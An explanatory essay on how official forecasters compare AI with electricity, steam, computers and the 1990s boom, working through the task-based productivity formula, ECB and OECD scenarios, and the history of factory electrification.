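# How historical technology analogies shape official forecasts of AI

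## What official forecasters compare AI with

Central banks, treasuries, fiscal councils and international bodies that forecast economic growth have recently had to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add. They have little data on its effects, because ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the current generation of AI to the general public, appeared only in late 2022. They therefore compare AI with technologies whose effects economists have had time to measure, chiefly steam power, electricity, the personal computer and the internet. Some comparisons are with economic shocks such as offshoring, in which firms moved work to cheaper countries.

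An official forecast can be a projection of what the body expects to happen, or a scenario, in which forecasters work out the consequences of one possible future without claiming to expect it. Officials present both kinds in speeches and formal publications, and many of the comparisons with older technologies appear in the speeches.

### Why forecasters need a view on AI

Interest rates, budgets and growth projections all depend on potential output, the most an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody observes it directly. Speaking as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), Warsh (2026, *In Our Time*) pointed out that officials see only economic activity and have to infer what is happening on the supply side.

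Potential output rises if people work more hours in total or produce more per hour. Output per hour worked is labour productivity. Forecasters often also separate out total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Estimates of AI's effect can use either measure, so readers need to know which one they are looking at. The same technology usually has a larger effect on labour productivity than on TFP, because labour productivity also rises when firms add capital such as servers and software.

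In the Bank of England's *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a speech to Sheffield's cutlery trade in May 2026, Governor Andrew Bailey said UK potential supply grew by about 2.8% a year between 1990 and 2006, with productivity contributing 2.4 percentage points. In the roughly fifteen years since the financial crisis, potential supply has grown by 1.3% a year, with productivity contributing 0.4 points. If AI added half a point a year to that contribution, it would more than double, and potential growth would rise to about 1.8%.

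A central bank uses its estimate of potential output to judge how fast the economy can grow before inflation rises. If the estimate is too high, the bank keeps interest rates too low and causes inflation; if it is too low, the bank holds back output and jobs unnecessarily. Potential growth depends on labour supply and productivity. In *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking*, a September 2024 speech, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said he expected AI to work mainly through productivity. By May 2026 the bank was already including limited gains from AI in its projections and its estimates of potential output, according to Alexopoulos (2026), an external deputy governor, in *AI is knocking*.

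To judge which way interest rates should move, officials need a view on when AI's gains will arrive as well as how large they will be. Investors were split over the direction of rates by April 2026, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). Some expected AI to push prices and rates down by expanding supply. Others expected data centre construction to raise electricity prices and long-term borrowing costs before any productivity gains arrived.

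Timing matters even more to a fiscal council, the independent body that checks a government's budget plans. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The central forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), which accompanied the October 2026 Budget, covers the five years to 2031-32. Before the 2025 Budget, *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) argued that the OBR's assumption about sustainable growth was a key reason the government would probably have to raise taxes. The OBR then judged that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in years six to ten, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). A five-year forecast would therefore miss most of that gain. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) reviews Britain's record from historical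 and international perspectives before setting out a central forecast and alternative scenarios, so its use of the past is explicit.

Officials quote estimates from international bodies. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) study estimating that almost 40% of jobs worldwide, and around 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Exposure means the share of jobs, tasks or output that AI could affect in principle. It is an upper limit on what AI could affect and doesn't show when the effects will occur. To turn exposure into a forecast, forecasters have to assume how much of the exposed work firms will actually give to AI, how soon, and how much this will save. They often draw on past technologies to make these assumptions.

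### How an analogy works

Most of the comparisons rely on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the whole economy, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Bailey used a local example to show what the concept excludes. Henry Bessemer's converter made steel cheap, and firms across the economy used it, but Bailey did not count steel as a general-purpose technology because it is a product. He also told the audience that GPT, economists' usual abbreviation for the term, has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

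Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is still an open question. Alexopoulos judged that it has many of the characteristics of one, but not yet all of them. Alexopoulos also allowed that it might level off as a powerful tool for particular tasks or sectors, in which case it would not bring massive productivity growth. Economists classify steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies because their effects eventually spread throughout the economy. A forecaster who puts AI in the same category therefore assumes that its effects will spread as widely, and leaves only the timing in question.

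A forecaster who uses an analogy carries an assumption from a past case to a present one. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey compared AI with electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not meaningfully boost productivity growth until four decades later. Bailey's comparison assumes that an invention brings large-scale benefits only once people have made complementary changes. He accepted that the cycle of innovation is much shorter now, but still thought it might take "somewhat longer" for AI to contribute substantially to growth.

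Past delays are a good guide to AI only to the extent that their causes still apply. As Nagel (2026), president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, explained in April, factories were slow to gain from electricity because firms installed electric motors without immediately reorganising production. The delay carries over to AI if firms have to redesign themselves around it in the same way, but much of the delay may not if they can run AI on computers and software they already own, which Lane gave as a reason to expect unusually fast and broad diffusion. Forecasters cannot determine which is true just from classifying both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies.

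Two curves come up constantly in this argument. An adoption curve plots the share of people, firms or tasks using a technology over time, and is usually S-shaped. The productivity J-curve plots measured productivity, which first dips because firms are spending money and effort on reorganising, and rises later. Lane used the term in this sense. In *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, used "J-curve" for adoption itself, slow at first and then accelerating, and expected a steeper one for AI. Adoption can rise well before productivity does, because a firm may give every employee a chatbot in a month but spend years working out what to do differently.

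When forecasters compare AI with an older technology, they carry over assumptions about more than timing. The assumptions that matter most concern speed of spread (how fast people and firms take a technology up), agency (its capacity to pursue goals through many steps without a person directing each one) and controllability (how far people can predict, limit, correct and stop what it does). An electric motor has no agency, and whoever runs the factory can switch it off. A forecaster who applies electricity's timeline to AI without considering these properties also assumes, probably without meaning to, that AI will lack agency and be just as controllable. Those assumptions are least safe for AI agents, also called autonomous systems, which plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision.

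### Who compares AI with what

Nearly every institution compares AI with electricity. The exception is the US Treasury, where Secretary Scott Bessent has preferred a comparison with the 1990s. In a January 2026 social media post quoted in *'90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (Wiseman, 2026), he wrote that the country could have a productivity boom like that decade's if the Fed did not hold it back. The other comparisons below come from speeches given between February and May 2026 and from the BIS's June 2024 annual report.

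| Body | Who and when | Past cases | What they drew from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Lane, March 2026 | Electricity, the internet, steam, information technology | AI can reshape production across the economy, and people are adopting it faster than the internet or the personal computer |
| Federal Reserve | Michael Barr, February 2026 | Steam, electricity, personal computers; also railways, fibre-optic cable and the dot-com boom | One scenario of gradual gains and one of disappointment |
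| Bank of England | Andrew Bailey, May 2026 | Steam, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, information processing and the internet | Large gains take time |
| Bank of Canada | Alexopoulos, May 2026 | Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computing, the internet | Jobs change over many years without falling in number overall |
| Bundesbank | Nagel, April 2026 | Steam, electricity, computing, the internet | Delay is normal, but could be considerably shorter for AI |
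| US Treasury | Scott Bessent, January 2026 | The 1990s productivity boom | The Fed should not brake |
| Bank for International Settlements | BIS, June 2024 | Electricity, the telephone, the internet, smartphones | Each wave has spread faster, and AI faster still |

The full text of Barr's speech is *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). On the same day, Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, spoke about AI to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group in a speech titled *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026).

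Officials cite many of the same technologies but draw different lessons from them. Nagel used electricity and computers to explain why gains come late, then cited AI's more than 1.2 billion users in under three years as a reason to expect a shorter wait. Alexopoulos was reassured by computerisation, which eliminated typists and switchboard operators and created IT departments without reducing total employment. Bailey reviewed much of the same history and concluded that it shows no single pattern in how technology affects jobs and living standards. Some of these comparisons date back at least to July 2024, when an ECB speech (ECB, 2024) likened AI to steam, electricity and the computer and cited Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

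These officials argue explicitly and cite evidence about how fast AI will spread. They say much less about its agency and controllability, and what they do say fits poorly with their comparisons. Lane allowed that AI "may increasingly act as an independent economic agent", one paragraph after likening it to electricity. Barr noted that agentic AI pursues general goals with limited human supervision. Bailey asked whether a machine that learns by trial and error is still set up to achieve our objectives, then said that this was not a question for that evening. Alexopoulos stated without qualification that humans remain in control, citing surveys about how people use AI at work today. Those surveys are decent evidence about 2026 but weak evidence about the end of a ten-year projection.

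At the IMF, as Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026) reported in October, the managing director was ambivalent about AI while Macklem was cautiously optimistic.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often officials compare AI with each earlier technology. The closest work is SUERF's policy brief *Mapping the central bank communication with AI*, which describes how researchers converted 20,000 speeches from more than 100 central banks into numerical form and mapped them. Their method could probably produce such a count. For now, claims that one comparison dominates rest on reading prominent speeches, whose speakers may not be typical.

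### Decorative and working analogies

Some of these comparisons are decorative, meaning that removing them would change no number, date or policy conclusion. The Bank of Canada's *Productivity in the age of AI* (2026), an explainer for the public, mentions electricity, computers and the internet near the top to show what a general-purpose technology is, but bases no numbers on them. Lane's opening reference to electricity and the internet is similar, since the analysis of the euro area draws on surveys, investment data and ECB staff research. Lane later remarked that the internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach the share of workers now using AI. That comparison contributes to the argument because it supports a claim about the speed of adoption. Lane treated speed as decisive for Europe, sketching a scenario in which slower adoption there widens the productivity gap with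 the United States.

Nagel called AI "the steam engine of the mind", reasoning that steam amplified physical labour and AI amplifies thinking. No figure in the speech comes from steam, but the analogy can still mislead. An amplifier leaves a person in charge, so the phrase implies that people stay in charge of AI. Later in the same speech, Nagel warned that autonomous AI agents could behave harmfully in the financial system, a risk the amplifier analogy leaves out.

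Other comparisons help the audience judge whether an estimate is plausible, though the estimate itself is not derived from them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that rapid adoption of AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries. Nagel compared this with the 0.7 points that information technology added in the United States in the late 1990s. His comparison flatters AI, because the OECD range assumes rapid adoption while economists measured the 1990s figure afterwards. Barr likewise observed that the top of one range for AI, 0.3 to 0.9 points of annual total factor productivity growth, would match the gains of the late 1990s.

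A working analogy determines the number, date or stance in an official forecast. Bailey's figures of eight decades for steam and four for electricity are working analogies because they are a large part of the case for expecting a wait. The precedents behind two of Barr's three scenarios are also working analogies. In the gradual scenario, AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps spreading a bit faster, and productivity grows about as strongly as in the late 1990s and early 2000s, or more. In the stalled scenario, progress or investment falters, and Barr cited overbuilt railways and fibre-optic networks to argue that the main danger would then shift from jobs to the financial system.

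Barr doesn't base the remaining scenario on a historical precedent, so neither its growth rate nor its timetable comes from history. In it, AI capabilities grow exponentially, AI agents replace a range of professional and service workers, and the economy booms while many people become unemployable. AI's agency matters most in this scenario. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted the gradual path better, without ruling the others out, and that may well have been right in February 2026. But forecasters can use data from the 1990s to quantify the gradual path and have nothing comparable for the rapid one. I suspect the gradual path looks more likely than it is because it is easier to quantify.

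Economists can analyse large-scale automation by reasoning from a mechanism instead of a precedent. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from October, argues that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output going to investment, and that the shrinking consumer market could then deprive AI innovation of its returns. This concern differs from the one about the slow reorganisation of factories.

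Treasury Secretary Bessent used the comparison with the 1990s to argue that the Fed has room to keep interest rates low. On CNBC, he recalled how Alan Greenspan had looked at productivity as Fed chairman. "We're seeing that same kind of productivity here," Bessent said, according to PolitiQuote's transcript, *I think we may be in a 1990s scenario*. In Wiseman's account, two Fed officials objected. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, disputed the lesson drawn from the 1990s, saying that Greenspan's insight had been a reason to hold off on raising rates and that nobody was then asking whether to cut them. Barr disputed the analogy's application to AI, arguing that firms borrowing to invest and households spending in expectation of higher wages would both push rates up.

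Before becoming chairman, Warsh had also argued that productivity gains from AI could justify lower rates. Warsh was more guarded in office. In August 2026 Warsh called AI the latest general-purpose technology and "potentially a new factor of production", and said one of the open questions was whether and when it would cause a sustained rise in productivity. A Fed task force is studying the matter, and Warsh said its recommendations would not affect current decisions.

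## How a comparison becomes a number

The ECB and the OECD both turn assumptions about AI into a growth figure with a formula from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argued that as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, a forecaster needs to know only what fraction of tasks it affects and how much it saves on each. Forecasters usually split the first quantity in two, because AI could help with far more work than firms have so far given it:

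> TFP gain over ten years ≈ exposed share of output × share adopted × average cost saving

Suppose 40% of output comes from tasks that AI could help with, firms use it for half of those tasks, and it cuts costs by 10% where they use it. The economy can then produce the same output with 2% fewer resources (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.02). Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore ends the decade about 2% higher than it would have been, which adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

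Past technologies mostly enter forecasts through the adopted share. Forecasters don't need a precedent to estimate exposure, because they can ask which of today's tasks AI could do, or to estimate the cost saving, which they take from experiments comparing people working with and without AI. But they can't observe how much work firms will have given to AI ten years from now, so the obvious substitute is the pace at which firms adopted computers or the internet.

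### Why multiplication works

Acemoglu's justification is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy that already uses its resources efficiently, a small cost reduction in one activity raises overall TFP by the size of the reduction times that activity's share of the economy.

If an insurer spends 10% of its costs on writing letters and software makes letters 20% cheaper, its total costs fall by 2% before it changes anything else. It may then write more letters, but the extra ones add very little because it was already writing letters up to the point where one more was barely worth the cost. Hulten's theorem extends this reasoning to the whole economy, so forecasters don't have to model how every firm, worker and customer will adjust.

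The approximation gets worse as the savings get larger. If letters become almost free, the insurer may find new uses for them, and the formula misses that gain. If it finds none, its savings can never exceed the 10% of costs that letters accounted for. Lane mentioned this "weakest link" constraint as a reason AI's total effect could stay contained if some tasks and industries prove hard to automate.

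### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu concluded that AI would probably raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay critical of his paper, traces the source of his inputs. Acemoglu started with 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could affect, which classed about 20% of tasks as exposed. He multiplied this by 23%, a separate study's estimate of the share of exposed tasks worth automating, to get 4.6% of tasks. A 0.66% gain then implies an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks. Labour accounts for 57% of their cost, so AI would save roughly a quarter of the labour cost.

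The 23% comes from comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of paying people to do it, and the calculation doesn't draw on any past technology. A forecaster who replaces it with an adoption curve from the personal computer era is answering a somewhat different question, about how quickly people take up new tools, and will usually get a larger number.

The other two terms also vary widely. The exposed share depends on what counts as exposed. The IMF study that Lane cited counts jobs and puts the share at around 60% in advanced economies, three times Acemoglu's share of tasks. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps Acemoglu's structure but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. On cost savings, Lane cited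 one experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%, and another in which an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour. The second result means about 13% less time per issue, so the first saving is about three times as large.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much updating a single term can change the estimate. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8% cut in task time. The aggregate estimate keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% exposure and 57% labour share but uses a productivity effect of 175.1%. Multiplying the three gives nearly 20% over ten years, about thirty times Acemoglu's result.

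Much of that increase comes from how the paper applied the formula. It left out the 23%, which assumes that firms use AI for every exposed task. It also used a rise in productivity where the formula calls for a fall in cost, and a cost cannot fall by more than 100%. If output per hour rises by 175%, each task takes about 64% less time. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%, and restoring the 23% reduces it to 1.7%. That is still two and a half times Acemoglu's figure, and that ratio is a fair measure of what better models add when everything else stays the same.

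### The ECB's scenarios

ECB staff have published their inputs, so their scenarios are the clearest case of a historical comparison setting an official number. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 40% more productive, in line with the average of recent studies. They also assume that either 40% or 50% of GDP is exposed, and run versions in which each share rises by ten percentage points over the decade. They model two paths for adoption. On the slow path, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, a pace taken from earlier general-purpose technologies. The fast path follows the ECB's survey of workers, in which 26% used AI two years after ChatGPT's release and 40% after three. On this path, staff then assume smaller increases in each later year.

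Lane presented the results in March 2026. The history of general-purpose technologies enters this exercise only through the assumption that 40% of employees will be using AI after ten years. With this slow adoption, AI raises TFP growth by around 0.2 percentage points a year. When staff instead use a faster adoption curve drawn from three years of survey data, the increase is 0.3 to 0.4 points, depending on exposure.

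The published inputs do not reproduce the published results. Exposure of 40%, adoption of 40% and a task gain of 40% multiply to 6.4% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year, three times the figure Lane gave. ECB staff presumably apply a further reduction. Multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% would bring 6.4% down to about 1.5%, close to the ten-year total that Reuters reported for the slow path. But no such step appears in the notes to the ECB's chart, and the match may be a coincidence.

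The table below is an illustration, not an ECB calculation. Exposure stays at 40% and only adoption changes. The average cost saving is set at 12%, chosen to bring the slow path close to the ECB's 0.2 points. The fast path extends the survey trend. Adoption rose by 15 points in 2025 and by 11 in 2026, and if each year's increase stays about three quarters of the one before, 78% of employees will use AI ten years after ChatGPT's release.

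| Adoption path | Exposed share | Adopted after ten years | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of past technologies | 40% | 40% | 12% | 1.9% | about 0.2 points |
| Pace since ChatGPT, slowing each year | 40% | 78% | 12% | 3.7% | just under 0.4 points |

The forecast almost doubles because adoption almost doubles. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two on adoption is off by the same factor on the gain. Raising exposure from 40% to 50% instead would increase the forecast by only a quarter.

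Canepa's Reuters article, *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years*, gives the ECB's scenarios as ten-year totals. The gain is at least 1.5 points at the pace of earlier innovations such as the internet, and more than 4 points if adoption continues at today's pace. The headline means that productivity would end the decade about 4% higher than it otherwise would, or about 0.4 points of extra growth a year, not that annual growth would rise by four points.

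Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, repeated the figures in December 2026. He put the gain at 0.3 to 0.4 points a year with swift and broad adoption and roughly half that with slower adoption (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). Vujčić also warned Europe against a second slow start like the one it made with digital technology in the 1990s and 2000s. He used the past pace as a warning about something policy can change, not as a prediction.

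By then, the share of workers using AI had already passed the level that the slow path reaches only after ten years. It was 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Slow adoption may well still be possible, but it would now have to mean that people use AI for little of their work, rather than that few people use it. Lane's speech gave some evidence for that. Two thirds of euro area firms reported that their employees used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly. The formula uses the share of exposed work that people do with AI, and a survey of who uses AI at all will overstate that share.

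### When the gains arrive

Multiplying the three terms gives the total gain for the decade but doesn't show when it arrives. Officials divide that total by ten to get an annual figure, which assumes the gain is spread evenly. Taken literally, though, the formula ties each year's gain to that year's rise in adoption, and on the fast path the largest rises are already over. With the numbers in the illustration, AI would have added about 0.7 points to euro area TFP growth in 2025 and 0.5 points in 2026, and two thirds of the ten-year gain would already have arrived.

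No gain close to what the formula implies has shown up. In March 2026 Lane described AI's aggregate effects on productivity as limited and uncertain. Either most people who use AI save much less than the figure used in the formula, or firms need years to turn a tool into higher output. In the second case the forecaster has to estimate the lag between adoption and gain, usually from the history of electricity.

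The OBR expects the opposite pattern, with most of the gain in years six to ten. Two forecasters could agree on exposure, adoption and savings, and therefore on the ten-year total, and still give a finance minister very different amounts to spend before the next election.

### Copying past growth directly

A forecaster can also skip the formula and assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel tried both approaches. In *AI and Growth*, they assumed that the productivity gains of the coming decade would match those of the electricity wave in 1920s Europe, which would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. After ten years, productivity would be almost 14% higher than otherwise.

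Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel then put their own reading of recent studies into Acemoglu's formula. In an article for a general audience, they gave the result as between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, because his 0.66% is a total for ten years and theirs is an annual rate. The bottom of their range matches his estimate, and the top is nearly eighteen times as high. Since the formula is the same throughout, the whole spread comes from the choice of studies.

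Copying growth directly from a precedent makes the forecast depend entirely on the comparison, because there is no separate term for exposure or adoption that new evidence could correct. A reader who thinks AI will spread faster than electricity, or affect fewer tasks, can adjust the forecast only by choosing a different precedent. The copied growth can also include effects unrelated to the technology. European growth in the 1920s, for example, included recovery from the First World War, which will not recur with AI. Electricity is on the list of precedents because it succeeded, and someone forecasting its effects in 1890 could not have known that it would. Alexopoulos similarly doubts whether AI will spread through the whole economy.

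But the direct method has an advantage over the formula. Growth in the 1920s included everything that electricity made possible, such as new products and new kinds of work, which a list of existing tasks leaves out. These probably explain part of the gap between 1.3 and 0.68 points, though nobody can say how much.

Aghion and Bunel used electricity to estimate when AI would raise productivity growth, as well as by how much. They reasoned that a thirty-year lag would put the effect in the next few years. This works if the lag is counted from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions, became prominent. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. Bailey counted four decades from Edison's power station of 1882. A forecaster who takes the length of the delay from electricity still has to decide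 which event in AI's history corresponds to the power station, and that decision can move the forecast by a generation.

### The OECD's range and the units problem

The OECD gets its figures by applying the task formula to each sector. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) open with the comparison to electricity, computers and the internet, then combine performance gains from individual studies, the exposure of different activities, and likely future adoption rates. The paper behind their summary, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, bases its adoption rates on harmonised measures of the share of firms using AI in each country and updated estimates of how that share will change. It gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the most exposed countries across three scenarios. The 0.8 to 1.3 points that Nagel quoted covers only rapid adoption, so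 its lower end is twice that of the full range.

These estimates differ between countries for reasons that have little to do with past technologies. Some countries get more of their output from highly exposed activities, and some take up AI faster. The paper belongs to a series that presents its authors' views, which are not necessarily the OECD's. Central bankers tend to leave out this distinction when they quote the number in speeches.

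The OECD's range measures labour productivity, while the ECB's measures TFP, so a reader cannot set them side by side. The OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024), which summarises an earlier estimate for the United States, gives both: 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The second pair is about one and a half times the first. The reason is that when TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable and firms buy more of it, which raises output per hour again. In the standard growth model, if firms keep their capital in proportion to output, then

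> labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

and a labour share of about two thirds gives the factor of one and a half. On the same conversion, the ECB's 0.3 to 0.4 points of TFP growth would be about 0.45 to 0.6 points of labour productivity growth. That lies inside the OECD's range, towards the bottom, whereas the unconverted figures make the two bodies look further apart than they are.

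| Estimate | What determines how far AI spreads | Points added to growth per year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 0.07 | TFP |
| ECB, slow path | Pace of past general-purpose technologies | about 0.2 | TFP |
| ECB, fast path | Survey of workers since ChatGPT | 0.3 to 0.4 | TFP |
| OECD, United States, 2024 | Assumed adoption rates | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
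| Filippucci and colleagues, most exposed G7 countries | Current use by firms, projected forward | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Their reading of recent studies | 0.07 to 1.24 (median 0.68) | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, electricity | Nothing separate: they copy 1920s growth | 1.3 | Productivity growth as a whole |

Most of the official estimates in the table are well below the 1.3 points from electricity, even though nearly every institution compares AI with electricity. The exception is the top of the G7 range, which is for labour productivity and assumes rapid adoption in the most exposed countries. For their slow path, ECB staff use the pace at which earlier general-purpose technologies were adopted, but not their effect on growth. This is defensible because the pace of adoption is easier to compare across technologies than the size of a boom. An official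 who calls AI the new electricity and then quotes 0.3 points a year is therefore using only a small part of the comparison.

### New tasks and faster research

Acemoglu's argument holds as long as AI's effects come from doing existing tasks more cheaply. Penn Wharton's economists note of the same framework that AI may also lead to entirely new tasks, which the two factors in the formula do not cover. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main complaint, arguing that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's impact on the whole economy but leaves out its most important channels. The complaint fairly limits what 0.66% can mean, but it is less useful for forecasting, because nobody can assign a share of output and a cost saving to a task that does not exist yet.

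The omission also conflicts with how officials use the past. Alexopoulos was reassured about jobs partly because computerisation created IT departments. A forecaster in 1970 who multiplied exposed typing by the saving per page would have left out the new tasks those departments do. The reassurance therefore relies on new tasks, whose effect the productivity forecast sets to zero.

Research is the other gap. Aghion and his co-authors described their median of 0.68 points as a lower bound because it leaves out AI automating the production of ideas, although they added that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters for a long forecast. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading. Once nearly everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing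 at its earlier rate. Technologies with longer-lived effects, which the dynamo and the microscope in the paper's subtitle represent, go on raising growth.

The task formula models AI as a single invention, like the light bulb, that raises output only while its use is spreading. Once firms have adopted AI for all the exposed work they are going to, the adopted share stops rising and the contribution to growth falls to zero, so a forecaster who extended the ECB's 0.3 to 0.4 points into a second or third decade would need another argument. Yet officials justify the comparison with electricity by calling AI a general-purpose technology, which by definition keeps improving and leads to further inventions, and the formula leaves those continuing inventions out.

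The difference matters to central banks because it affects interest rates. Lane considered what each case would do to the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which people want to save as much as firms want to invest. If AI follows the usual S-shaped adoption curve and raises only the level of productivity, the natural rate may rise for a time but eventually returns to where it was. If AI speeds up innovation itself, both growth and the natural rate stay permanently higher. A forecast built on the task formula assumes the first case rather than inferring it from evidence.

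## Electricity and the expected delay

Forecasters who expect AI's gains to arrive late usually base that expectation on the history of electricity. Their evidence comes mainly from American factories between the 1880s and the 1920s. Manufacturers could buy reliable electric motors starting in 1885, but manufacturing productivity took off only after the First World War. Economic historians can explain this delay fairly well.

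### How electricity changed factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how this constrained managers. They had to place machines in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

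Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, the year after Edison began selling power. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. They could then switch off a motor when its group was idle, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

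The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order work moved through the plant and use cranes anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that switching to electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

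Two decades then passed before unit drive became the usual method. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to motors. Most factories that used motors in 1909 still generated their own electricity. Few owners would scrap equipment that worked, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

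The productivity gain was very large when it came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It rose by 76% over that decade, compared with 22% for the whole private economy. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Devine's figures for output per hour show the same break, with growth of 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after. The 3.1% average includes later decades, but in the 1920s alone his index rises by about 5.6% a year.

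Electricity was only part of that common cause. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that growth-accounting studies credit it with between a quarter and a half of the rise in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s. David and Wright point to a second cause, the rising cost of labour. The war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade before. Employers therefore had a new reason to economise on labour just as cheap utility power became available. If higher wages helped determine when the boom came, the forty-year delay was partly due to war and immigration law, which makes it a weaker guide to how long a new technology takes to raise productivity.

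Damron checked the gains factory by factory, using reports that North Carolina collected between 1905 and 1926. The share of the state's textile producers using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over those years. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. The extra machinery and energy they bought explained little of the rise in output per worker, and neither better products nor night shifts accounted for it. That leaves reorganised production as a likely explanation.

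In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economist Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. His much-cited 1990 article made the case more briefly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. David also stressed that the path from one technology to the next depends on circumstances and earlier choices. A speech that reduces the history to a number of years leaves out that point.

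### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) later offered a general theory of why productivity statistics disappoint early in the adoption of a general-purpose technology. Firms adopting such a technology buy equipment, but they also pay people to redesign processes, train staff and adapt software. Statisticians count those wages as a cost but do not count the redesigned process as something the firm has produced, so productivity looks lower than it is. When the redesign later helps the firm sell more, statisticians have no record of the asset, so they credit the extra sales to productivity, which then looks higher than it is.

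Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, and output falls to 90. The next year all 100 are back in production and each makes 15% more, so output is 115. In official figures, output falls 10% and then rises 28%. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output, they would have recorded no fall and then a 15% rise.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the hidden investment from share prices. When a firm's market value exceeded its recorded assets, they attributed part of the difference to assets that accountants miss. They estimated that the level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Those figures cover computer hardware, software and related investment, and the effect they found for AI was small but growing. The method depends on investors being right,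 but a high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or optimism, which is a serious drawback when applying the method during an AI investment boom.

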